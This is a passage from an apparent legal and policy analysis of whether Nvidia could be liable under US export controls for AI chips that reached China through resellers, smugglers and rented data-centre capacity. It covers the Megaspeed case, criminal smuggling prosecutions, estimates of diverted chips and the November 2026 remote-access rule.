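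Teter seems to have taken the same view in October 2025. Megaspeed told Nvidia that Malaysian officials were inspecting the facility, and he blocked sales because Nvidia's own staff could not inspect it.

### What only internal documents could show

The public evidence is enough to say that Nvidia had reason in 2023 to ask who owned Megaspeed, and that by mid-2025 it had more reason to ask where Megaspeed's chips were. The evidence does not show that anyone at Nvidia was aware of a high probability of diversion, and the authorities have not established that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

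The file from the 2023 review should show whether Nvidia's staff knew about the shell company and what Megaspeed told them about its parent. If the staff identified a parent in China and Nvidia still sold Megaspeed H100s without a licence after 17 November, the case against Nvidia would not depend on proving that the chips were diverted. The shell company would be much less damaging to Nvidia than it looks now if the staff had relied on convincing documents that the parent was in Singapore.

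Nvidia's order and shipping records would show whether it supplied anything to Megaspeed between June and October 2025. The history of its block list should show who added Megaspeed and when. Emails from late 2024 and May 2025 could show whether the compliance team knew about the government's checks and the request for records, and whether anyone suggested pausing shipments.

Some of the evidence is in Megaspeed's files rather than Nvidia's. Its contracts with the Alibaba unit should specify whether the deposits paid for rented computing power or for servers. If they paid for servers, the contracts would also show where Megaspeed had agreed to deliver them.

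## Chips sold through server makers and resellers

Nvidia typically sells data-centre GPUs to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which sells the finished machines to a cloud company, sometimes through a reseller. Many companies that end up with Nvidia's chips have therefore never dealt with Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that Megaspeed, however, reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

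### Who counts as the exporter

Under the EAR, an export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer (in-country) changes the end user or end use within one foreign country. Part 744 (eCFR) covers all three. The table shows the path of some servers from a maker in California to an unlawful buyer in China.

| Step | Who is responsible for it | Role under the EAR |
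|---|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers GPUs to a server maker in California | Nvidia | None, because nothing leaves the country |
| The servers go from California to a cloud company in Singapore | The server maker | Exporter |
| The cloud company moves them to its data centre in Malaysia | The cloud company | Reexporter |
| It sells them to another company in Malaysia | The cloud company | Transferor |
| The new owner sends them to Shenzhen | The new owner | Reexporter |

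Whoever makes a shipment normally has to get the licence for it, so the new owner breaks the law by making the last shipment without one. If the server maker knows from the start that the servers are going to Shenzhen, it breaks the law too, because the EAR treat an export that only passes through other countries as an export to the final country.

If the server maker is in Taiwan, nothing leaves the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still brings the chips under the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces that rule against foreign companies. In June 2026 it announced that Bosch, the German engineering company, would pay $36 million for exporting about $72 million worth of sensors and software to Huawei from outside the United States. But Bosch dealt directly with Huawei and its affiliates, so the case is of little help in predicting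 how BIS would treat a supplier several steps removed from the buyer.

### When Nvidia answers for someone else's shipment

Nvidia does not break the EAR merely because one of its chips ends up in Shenzhen. A supplier further up the chain is usually liable only if it knew something about the violation, whereas the company that ships the chip there without a licence can be liable without that knowledge.

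The most direct way to hold Nvidia liable is under section 764.2(e), which bans anyone, not just exporters, from going ahead with a transaction despite a known violation. If a server maker's salesman tells Nvidia that an order for 5,000 GPUs is really for a customer in Shenzhen, and Nvidia delivers them anyway, Nvidia has probably violated the section even though it only moved the chips within California.

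Section 764.2(b) forbids causing, aiding, inducing or permitting a violation by someone else. It does not mention knowledge, so BIS could try to use it against a supplier that was merely careless. That reading seems too broad for an ordinary sale of chips. If selling goods that are later diverted counts as "causing" the diversion, Nvidia would be liable for every smuggled GPU. The provision fits better if a supplier helped in some specific way, for instance by moving a suspicious order to the front of the queue after its own staff had objected.

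Conspiracy requires an agreement, which prosecutors can infer from conduct. Two Supreme Court cases apply this rule to suppliers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat men who supplied sugar and yeast to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The Court stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product with an obvious potential for illegal use, so the company could infer more from huge and repeated orders. Advanced chips are more like morphine than sugar, although a real data-centre company can lawfully use an enormous number of them.

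### "Not my customers"

Huang gave his best answer to this when he told Senator Kim that the final users are hard to identify because they are "not my customers" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman).

The server maker chooses its buyers, negotiates with them and knows where it delivers. If a buyer lies, it lies to the server maker, and Nvidia may never learn of the lie or the facts that would expose it. BIS lets a seller that sees no red flags rely on what its customer says, and Nvidia could reasonably trust a large American server maker with its own compliance team.

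Huang's argument that end users are hard to identify is weak as a statement of law. The red-flag guidance tells sellers to ask about those end users when something looks wrong, and section 764.2(e) applies whether or not the violator is a customer. Nvidia can only argue, as a matter of evidence, that it was too far from the end users to know, and the strength of that argument depends on what it learns about the companies below its customers in the supply chain.

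Nvidia sometimes learns a lot about customers who buy through a middleman. Epoch AI cites press reporting on a broker, calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to look past the middleman, and it did. The visit also helps Nvidia's defence a little, because Epoch AI still counts the chips among those that reached China, so even an inspection evidently did not stop them.

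Nvidia can also learn about buyers when it allocates scarce chips, because it has to decide which server makers get them first and it is natural to ask which data centres are waiting. Nvidia has some power over where the servers go, too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, repeats a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries in the November rule. If the report is right, Nvidia could have asked the same partners to stop supplying a particular suspect buyer, which it did not automatically do when it blocked Megaspeed.

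Nvidia usually learns less from repairs and software. A warranty claim can reveal a GPU's serial number and perhaps its location, but customers often send claims to the server maker, and someone running a smuggled server has good reason not to file one. A buyer with 10,000 GPUs running day and night should need some replacements, so a complete absence of claims could also be a clue. Paid software licences carry a customer's name, but basic drivers are free to download.

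The defence that someone else built the servers is weakest when the buyer has an official status from Nvidia. Megaspeed was an Nvidia Cloud Partner. So was Aperia, a Singapore company whose chief executive is on trial on charges of running a smuggling operation, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* He has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia can hardly claim not to know a cloud company that it publicly endorses.

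### What the smuggling prosecutions show

American prosecutors have brought several cases over smuggled Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five of them. The table shows the best-documented cases. Everything in it is an allegation except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Defendants | Goods | False buyer or destination | Charges and pleas |
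|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; Willy Sun, a broker | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | A company in Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty and Chang is at large |
| Hao Global, Houston | Alan Hsu and his company | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | False recipients on shipping papers | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
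| Gong and Yuan, Houston | The owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Virginia IT company with a Beijing parent | Nvidia GPUs | Customers in the US or in countries that needed no licence | Charged in late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Four people, including the owner of an electronics company in Alabama | 400 A100s exported, and two more shipments that officers stopped | A Florida company with "Realtor" in its name | Charged in November 2025 |

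The Supermicro case is by far the largest. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* calls the server maker only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the three men worked for or with it. Prosecutors allege that the men had the Southeast Asian company order the servers, prepared false records naming it as the end user, and sent the servers on to China in disguised packaging. When Supermicro's compliance team inspected in August 2025, it allegedly counted 2,107 servers that were non-working replicas.

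AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice. He has also agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea makes it hard to doubt that someone ran such a scheme, but it does not prove that Liaw took part. Liaw's next court date is in May 2027.

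The case names neither Supermicro nor Nvidia as a defendant, and prosecutors describe Supermicro's compliance team as a target of the deception. This helps Nvidia, because if a co-conspirator inside the company that built the servers could fool that company's own auditors, Nvidia was even less able to notice. Supermicro is more exposed than it looks, because Liaw was a director and senior vice president, and BIS can impute an employee's knowledge to a firm. Supermicro had also broken export rules once before, over Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). A careful supplier would know that history, but it is weak evidence about any order in 2024.

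According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian company could not store or use the quantities it was buying. Grunewald cites reporting that a Bangkok firm, OBON, received the roughly $2.5 billion in servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in total. Anyone who knew the buyer's name and the size of its orders could have made that comparison. Supermicro knew both, but it is not public whether Nvidia did.

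In the Houston case, Hsu and his company admitted exporting and trying to export the GPUs with falsified paperwork. More than $50 million that originated in China helped pay for the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that reached China. Those chips would be worth well under half of the $160 million. The same investigation led to the charges against Gong and Yuan. The complaint against Gong describes straw purchasers, who pose as the real buyers while ordering for someone else.

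The Tampa case shows how little Nvidia may see of a sale through a reseller. According to OODA Loop, the Alabama company Bitworks acquired the GPUs legally and then sold them to Janford Realtor. Prosecutors allege in the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) that Janford never took part in a property deal. An apparent estate agent buying data-centre chips is an obvious red flag, but the person who saw it was the owner of Bitworks, who prosecutors say was in on the plan. In a Los Angeles case, according to EconoTimes, the goods left for Singapore or Malaysia with paperwork that appeared valid, at a time when neither destination needed a licence.

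Other cases follow the same pattern. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second federal case from March 2026, worth about $170 million. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, entered China. The server maker Gigabyte says a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs seen in Shanghai was a licensed sample that went to Malaysia in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got from Malaysia to China, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

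In its announcements, the Justice Department does not accuse Nvidia of anything or say that the smugglers deceived it. The smugglers it describes lied mostly to server makers, shippers and officials. Overall, the prosecutions support Huang's account of where diversion happens. They support him less on whether anyone could have noticed it, because in the two cases with the clearest details, the buyer was obviously implausible.

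### How many chips reached China

C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are reliable but very small, because C4ADS counted only chips named in documents, and smugglers avoid naming them.

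Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip more powerful than the H100 counts as several H100s. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with publicly alleged diversions, discounts them for false or exaggerated reports, and scales them up for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells.

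The first calculation is very sensitive to the share of smuggling that comes to light. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If they are a quarter of the true total, which is Epoch AI's middle guess, then

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

but the answer is about 190,000 if 80% comes to light and 1.5 million if only 10% does. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible. Its list of allegations also leans heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed, which supply nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on it. The Megaspeed figure comes from 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia could not find in an audit, and Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI does allow for the possibility that none of them went to China.

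The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates and Epoch AI's grey-market calculation is limited evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method. An error in the original would probably affect all three.

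The largest estimate is from November 2026, when SemiAnalysis said that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to a number of chips at one kilowatt per GPU. The resulting 1.5 million is on the high side, because Nvidia's H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, which gives fewer than 1.2 million. Blackwell servers draw roughly 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, which gives about 840,000, though each of those chips is much more powerful.

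SemiAnalysis compares the number of GPUs that leave factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and it has always found fewer than left the factories. But GPUs in warehouses or undisclosed data centres would also be missing from its count. Most of the firm's sources are private, and it sells the detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check the main calculation.

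The evidence that Nanos and colleagues publish comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in exports to China. Even a server that went lawfully through a third country would add to this gap, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The prices are better evidence. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. On this basis, the firm finds at least $11 billion worth of servers in 2026.

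At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. They would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, depending on the model, so the public figures account for at most about a quarter of the headline estimate. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes, including the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes is the largest source. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a narrower comparison by Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz, supports the general picture. It found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

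It seems very likely that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents have reached China, and quite possible that the number is now above a million, but any precise figure would be overconfident.

In October 2026, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after a security firm found 32 B300s in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, Tom's Hardware reports in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The firm could not tell where the chips physically were. Nvidia's phrase is defensible as a comparison with the world's AI computing power, since Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of that total. But it is badly misleading about China, where the same 660,000 would be roughly a third of all computing power, because the controls exist to limit what China has.

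### Whether a large total proves knowledge

A charge against Nvidia would have to concern particular sales, and a national total does not identify any. A seller who knew only that 3% of all GPUs go to smugglers would have no reason to think that a given order was going to them. Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026 and SemiAnalysis in November, so neither estimate can show what Nvidia's staff knew in 2024.

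The total still matters, because it changes what a red flag means. Suppose server makers supply 100 new cloud companies in Southeast Asia, and that 20 of them are diverting servers. Suppose also that three-quarters of the diverting companies have ordered far more than their buildings can run, and that only one in 20 of the honest ones has. The seller will see this mismatch in 15 diverting companies and four honest ones, so a company that shows it is diverting with a probability of

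15 ÷ (15 + 4) ≈ 79%

If only one of the 100 companies were diverting chips, a company with the same mismatch would have about a 13% chance of being the diverter. The numbers are invented, but they show why a mismatch is more likely to indicate diversion when diversion is common. A seller who knows that smuggling is common has less excuse for accepting a thin explanation, and may have "an awareness of a high probability" of diversion based on facts that would otherwise mean little.

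Nvidia could have learned that smuggling was common from press reports published before the 2026 estimates. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were selling restricted chips in China, and the New York Times found a similar number the next month. After that summer, a compliance team could not reasonably treat diversion through Southeast Asia as a remote possibility. This is a reason to judge Nvidia's checks from late 2024 onwards more strictly, but investigators still need evidence about the individual buyer.

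### Chinese-owned buyers in California

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, which belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company. The other is Aivres, a server maker formerly named after its Chinese parent, Inspur. Both are official Nvidia partners, and Aivres has the highest partner level, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). US authorities have accused neither of wrongdoing.

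In 2024, Nvidia needed a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, but not to one in California. The chip controls apply to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a delivery within California is none of these. BIS explains in the Federal Register that the Entity List adds licence requirements to the same three kinds of transaction when a listed organisation is a party.

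Aivres, a Californian company, must determine whether it needs a licence when it sends the servers abroad. It would have needed one to ship H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia, because its ultimate parent is Chinese. Until November 2026, it could generally sell them to a Malaysian-owned company there without a licence, provided it knew of no forbidden use or destination.

Aivres is still not on the Entity List, but its sole owner, Inspur Electronic, is. BIS listed Inspur Group, which owns a third of Inspur Electronic, in 2023, and added Inspur Electronic itself in March 2025 (Reuters and SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Affiliates Rule covered companies like Aivres for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, but it controlled exports, so it would not obviously have stopped Nvidia from delivering chips within California.

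The New York Times found that Aivres took its new name after the 2023 listing and kept the same offices and staff, according to Eastern Mirror. From April 2024 to February 2026 it exported Blackwell servers worth about $3 billion to Southeast Asia. The buyers, Megaspeed and another company in Malaysia, Aolani, both served Chinese customers. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with the rules, according to Asia Times.

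Aivres's ownership probably was "well-known". Reuters reports that after the 2023 listing, chip companies were trying to work out whether they had to stop supplying Inspur's subsidiaries, so it would be surprising if Nvidia had not known who owned Aivres. Geraghty's complaint is that Nvidia had to know its buyers, but in this case it very likely did, and the law still allowed the sale.

Knowing who owned Aivres gave Nvidia a reason to ask where Aivres was sending the servers. If Nvidia knew that Aivres was about to supply a company that diverted them, section 764.2(e) would also apply to the delivery in California. The export records run until February 2026, about four months after Teter blocked Megaspeed. It is therefore worth finding out when Aivres last supplied Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew about it.

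Aivres also exported servers to a company in Jakarta that was not suspected of smuggling. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs there. The GPUs stayed in Indonesia, and lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

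## Chips that stay abroad and are rented to Chinese companies

INF Tech could use Blackwell chips in Jakarta because it rented them and never owned or imported them. BIS had distinguished renting out computing power from exporting chips since 2009. The rule of 19 November 2026 narrowed that distinction, and Nvidia now has to think about who rents from its customers.

### How a company uses chips in another country

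An engineer in Shanghai can log in to servers in Jakarta, upload code and data, and start training a model. The chips do the same arithmetic as they would in Shanghai. When training ends, the engineer downloads the model's weights. A trillion weights at 8 bits each make a file of one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second.

Training data can be very large. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending the data over the internet would have taken too long. A Chinese company that rents servers abroad can also leave its finished model on them and serve users from there.

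Big Chinese companies rent this way too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Norwegian data centre run by Nscale, a British neocloud (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Nscale's contract was with ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary Spring, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

### The law before November 2026

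The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, because the provider keeps its machines and sends the customer no controlled items. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in countries where the chips could not be sent without a licence.

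When BIS tightened its rules on AI chips in October 2023, it said it was concerned that China could use rented computing to undermine them. It asked the public how to respond but did not restrict the rentals.

The rules therefore treated owning and renting chips very differently. In 2024, a seller would have needed a licence to sell 1,000 H100s to a ByteDance subsidiary for its own data centre in Norway, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. If a Norwegian company had bought the same chips and rented all of them to ByteDance, the seller generally would not have needed a licence.

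BIS narrowed the gap slightly on 13 May 2025, the day it published its guidance on chip diversion. In a separate policy statement, it warned that existing rules could require a licence when someone knew that chips would train an AI model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covered three groups:

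- sellers supplying a data centre that would do such training
- data centres that already had the chips and began using them for it
- Americans who supported the training in other ways, even if they exported nothing

The statement did not stop an ordinary Chinese company from renting chips to train a chatbot. A seller was also unlikely to know what a model was for, unless the renter was, for example, a military research institute. So the warning directly affected few sales, but it gave sellers a reason to ask who the renters were.

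### What section 744.24 controls

In November 2026 BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, whether supplying chips to a data centre requires a licence depends on who will use them over the network. Wiley observes that the rule does not entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on remote access.

A seller needs a licence if it knows at the time of the transaction that the chips will be used in a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Knowledge has its usual definition, which includes awareness of a high probability. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company buys H100s for its own data centre in Norway.

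The control covers indirect access. If a Singapore software company rents 1,000 H100s and lets a developer in Shenzhen use them, the location of the developer's headquarters matters. The control also covers chips inside foreign-made machines, however small their share of the machine's value. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a little controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster explain that sellers can't use that exemption here.

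Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media feed, are exempt. BIS says they don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore rent chips for TikTok's recommendations without triggering the requirement, but not for training a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, and a data centre that only rents out machines may not be able to tell which one its customer is running.

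The table compares four arrangements for H100s in Norway, which is not among the five countries the November rule added to the list of destinations needing a licence. It assumes that the seller knows about the arrangement but does not know of any forbidden military or weapons use.

| Arrangement | Sale in 2024 | Sale since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ByteDance subsidiary buys 1,000 for itself | Licence | Licence |
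| A Norwegian company buys 1,000 and rents them to ByteDance to train a chatbot | No licence | Licence |
| The Norwegian company rents only 500 to ByteDance, and none to other Chinese companies | No licence | No licence |
| The Norwegian company rents 1,000 to ByteDance for TikTok's recommendations | No licence | No licence |

A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas appears to be outside the rule, because a delivery within the United States is not an export.

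### The threshold in chips

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre can rent out 94 eight-chip servers to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, but a 95th would put it above. Those 95 servers draw just under one megawatt, about a tenth of the power level at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommends additional scrutiny.

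The B200 can do about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. For this chip the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

or 41 full servers. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway come to at least 72,000,000 TPP, six times the threshold. Different chips add up, so 400 H100s and 200 B200s together exceed it (about 13.5 million), although neither group does alone.

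Only the computing that goes to Chinese and other covered companies counts towards the threshold, so a data centre with 50,000 GPUs can rent 300 B200s to a Chinese start-up. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups rent 300 each, it is less clear whether the two rentals are added together, because BIS's preamble refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that they are, and a cautious operator would add them.

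These limits are low compared with the clusters that leading AI companies use, but they still leave room for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP and slower connections between chips. On 750 chips that would take

2,800,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,730 hours

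or a little over five months. TPP measures speed rather than total work, so a company that rents 750 H100s for a year gets far more computing than one that rents 800 for a week, yet only the second is above the threshold.

### Linked data centres, later changes and the 90-day deadline

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one customer's chips between two linked buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a digital link is enough. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

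Under this definition, a Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites could make them count as linked. But it could easily run copies of a finished model at all ten, since each copy needs only one or a few servers. The threshold therefore probably limits large training runs better than it limits how many people a Chinese company can serve.

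The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s for European customers, loses those customers a year later and wants to rent the chips to a company in Beijing. The change of use counts as a transfer, so the data centre needs a licence even though no chip moves. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips by then, including a second-hand buyer.

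Nvidia wouldn't be responsible for the change just because it made the chips, but section 764.2(e) could apply if Nvidia kept repairing the servers while knowing that the data centre had no licence.

Data centres that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to change it before the deadline. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is unusual because BIS normally responds to a violation with a penalty. The reason may be that a data centre that carries on with an existing contract has not exported, reexported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. BIS can still make it very hard for that data centre to buy more chips.

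### What Nvidia now has to find out

In 2024 a seller usually didn't have to look beyond the neocloud's owners. Now it also has to consider the neocloud's customers, their parent companies, and anyone those customers resell computing to.

The Norwegian contract shows how hard this can be. A seller who asked Nscale for its customers would have been given the name Spring, which suggests neither a Chinese company nor ByteDance. Morales reports that Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The seller would have had to trace Spring's ownership in the Singapore register, just as it would for a buyer. The effort would have been justified, because a customer that provides 73% of a neocloud's revenue is the first one to look up.

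A seller can reasonably ask a neocloud for a list of its large tenants and their ultimate parents, the number and type of chips each tenant will use, and which of the neocloud's sites are linked. It can also require the neocloud to report changes. If a new neocloud has no tenants yet, the seller can ship without this particular licence unless it knows of a high probability that Chinese companies will rent more than the permitted amount. The seller could hardly ignore a business plan that names Chinese developers as the main market.

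Selling through a server maker makes all this harder for Nvidia, which may know nothing about the renters. Huang told Senator Kim that the users are "not my customers". That answer roughly matched the law on rentals in 2024, when a seller seldom needed to know who the renters were, but it is weaker under the new rule. Nvidia can still say that it lacked knowledge of the renters, but their identity can now affect the licence.

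### Whether the earlier rentals were legal

BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. If those projects were already illegal, sellers who supplied them before November 2026 could be at risk.

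The best argument for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the wording of its older headquarters test, which it applied to chips "for an entity" based in China or with a Chinese parent. Suppose a neocloud orders 2,000 chips only because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, has chosen the chip model and has paid a deposit. It is natural to say that those chips are for the Chinese company, regardless of who is named on the invoice.

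However, the example in the regulation is a cloud provider headquartered in China and located elsewhere, which receives the chips itself rather than renting time on another company's. BIS had also told the industry twice that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR. Its May 2025 warning singled out military and weapons uses, which would have made little sense if every large rental to a Chinese company already needed a licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the power was missing or in doubt.

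The courts would probably be sceptical of BIS as well. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency generally cannot make a rule retroactive unless Congress expressly allowed it. BIS could reply that it is only explaining what the old rule always meant. But in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Court said judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of a regulation if that reading creates "unfair surprise". A company that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could fairly claim to be surprised.

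A seller that supplied a genuine, non-Chinese neocloud in 2024 most likely broke no rule merely because Chinese companies rented the chips, even if the seller knew about the rentals. BIS has a better case where the neocloud was little more than a name on the contract and the Chinese company controlled the hardware, because BIS could then argue that the chips had not been rented at all.

In Megaspeed's case, if the Alibaba unit's deposits paid for computing power in Malaysia, they would not by themselves show that Nvidia made an unlawful sale before June 2025.

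### Objections to the rule and the replies

*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia warned its customers about the rule within days, and that the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. The warning was sensible, because a neocloud in Norway may not realise that it now needs an American licence to take on a Chinese tenant. It also helps Nvidia to have a record that it told its customers, but having sent the warning, Nvidia can't easily claim later that it never thought about their tenants.

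Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues in the public comments. Operators can reasonably complain that a company that connects sites in three countries, so that one can take over if another fails, would have to count all its Chinese customers together. The company also has to find out, without access to American intelligence, who owns those customers, and decide by February whether to end contracts that were probably lawful when it signed them.

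A broader objection is that renting is the safer way for Chinese companies to get American computing power. A data centre can cut off a tenant that turns out to work for the army, which nobody can do with a smuggled server in Shenzhen. Losing access abroad would also give Chinese companies more reason to buy Chinese or smuggled chips.

Supporters of the rule have a good reply to the first point. Cutting off a customer doesn't recover the model weights it has already downloaded, so being able to switch off the chips helps only if someone spots the problem before training ends. The second point is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on how many chips China can make or smuggle. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, a short article for National Review, calls the old position a big loophole and its closure "good (and overdue) news". He also says Beijing might retaliate, perhaps by restricting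 rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

Stuttaford cites reports that the Commerce Department leaned towards a more lenient approach than others in the administration, which may help explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Commerce still has to decide the licence applications. If it approves most of them, Chinese companies will keep renting chips much as before, but BIS will at least know where the chips are and who is using them.

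## Checking where chips are after the sale

A neocloud can be honest about its owners, building and tenants on the day it buys 1,000 servers, and still resell half of them a year later. The EAR do not generally require the seller to watch for this. If the seller shipped lawfully and knew of no plan to divert the servers, it does not break the law by losing track of them.

Some duties continue after delivery. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as regular reports on where the goods are. It could rarely do this in Singapore and Malaysia while most sales there needed no licence, but it can now. A seller must also correct information it gave BIS that turns out to be wrong. If its licence application names a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the seller later learns that the servers went somewhere else, it will probably have to tell BIS. Otherwise, reporting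 a diversion is generally voluntary under the EAR.

### When new information stops further business

Information a seller gets after delivery mainly limits what it can do next. Suppose a customer sends Nvidia a failed GPU, and Nvidia traces the serial number to a server it knows was taken to Shenzhen without a licence. Section 764.2(e) then bars Nvidia from repairing the GPU without BIS's permission, and probably from providing paid software support for that server.

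An Entity List entry stops some business even if nobody has diverted anything. Since 23 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send Megaspeed a replacement GPU, even for a server it bought lawfully and still runs in Malaysia.

### Inspectors and auditors

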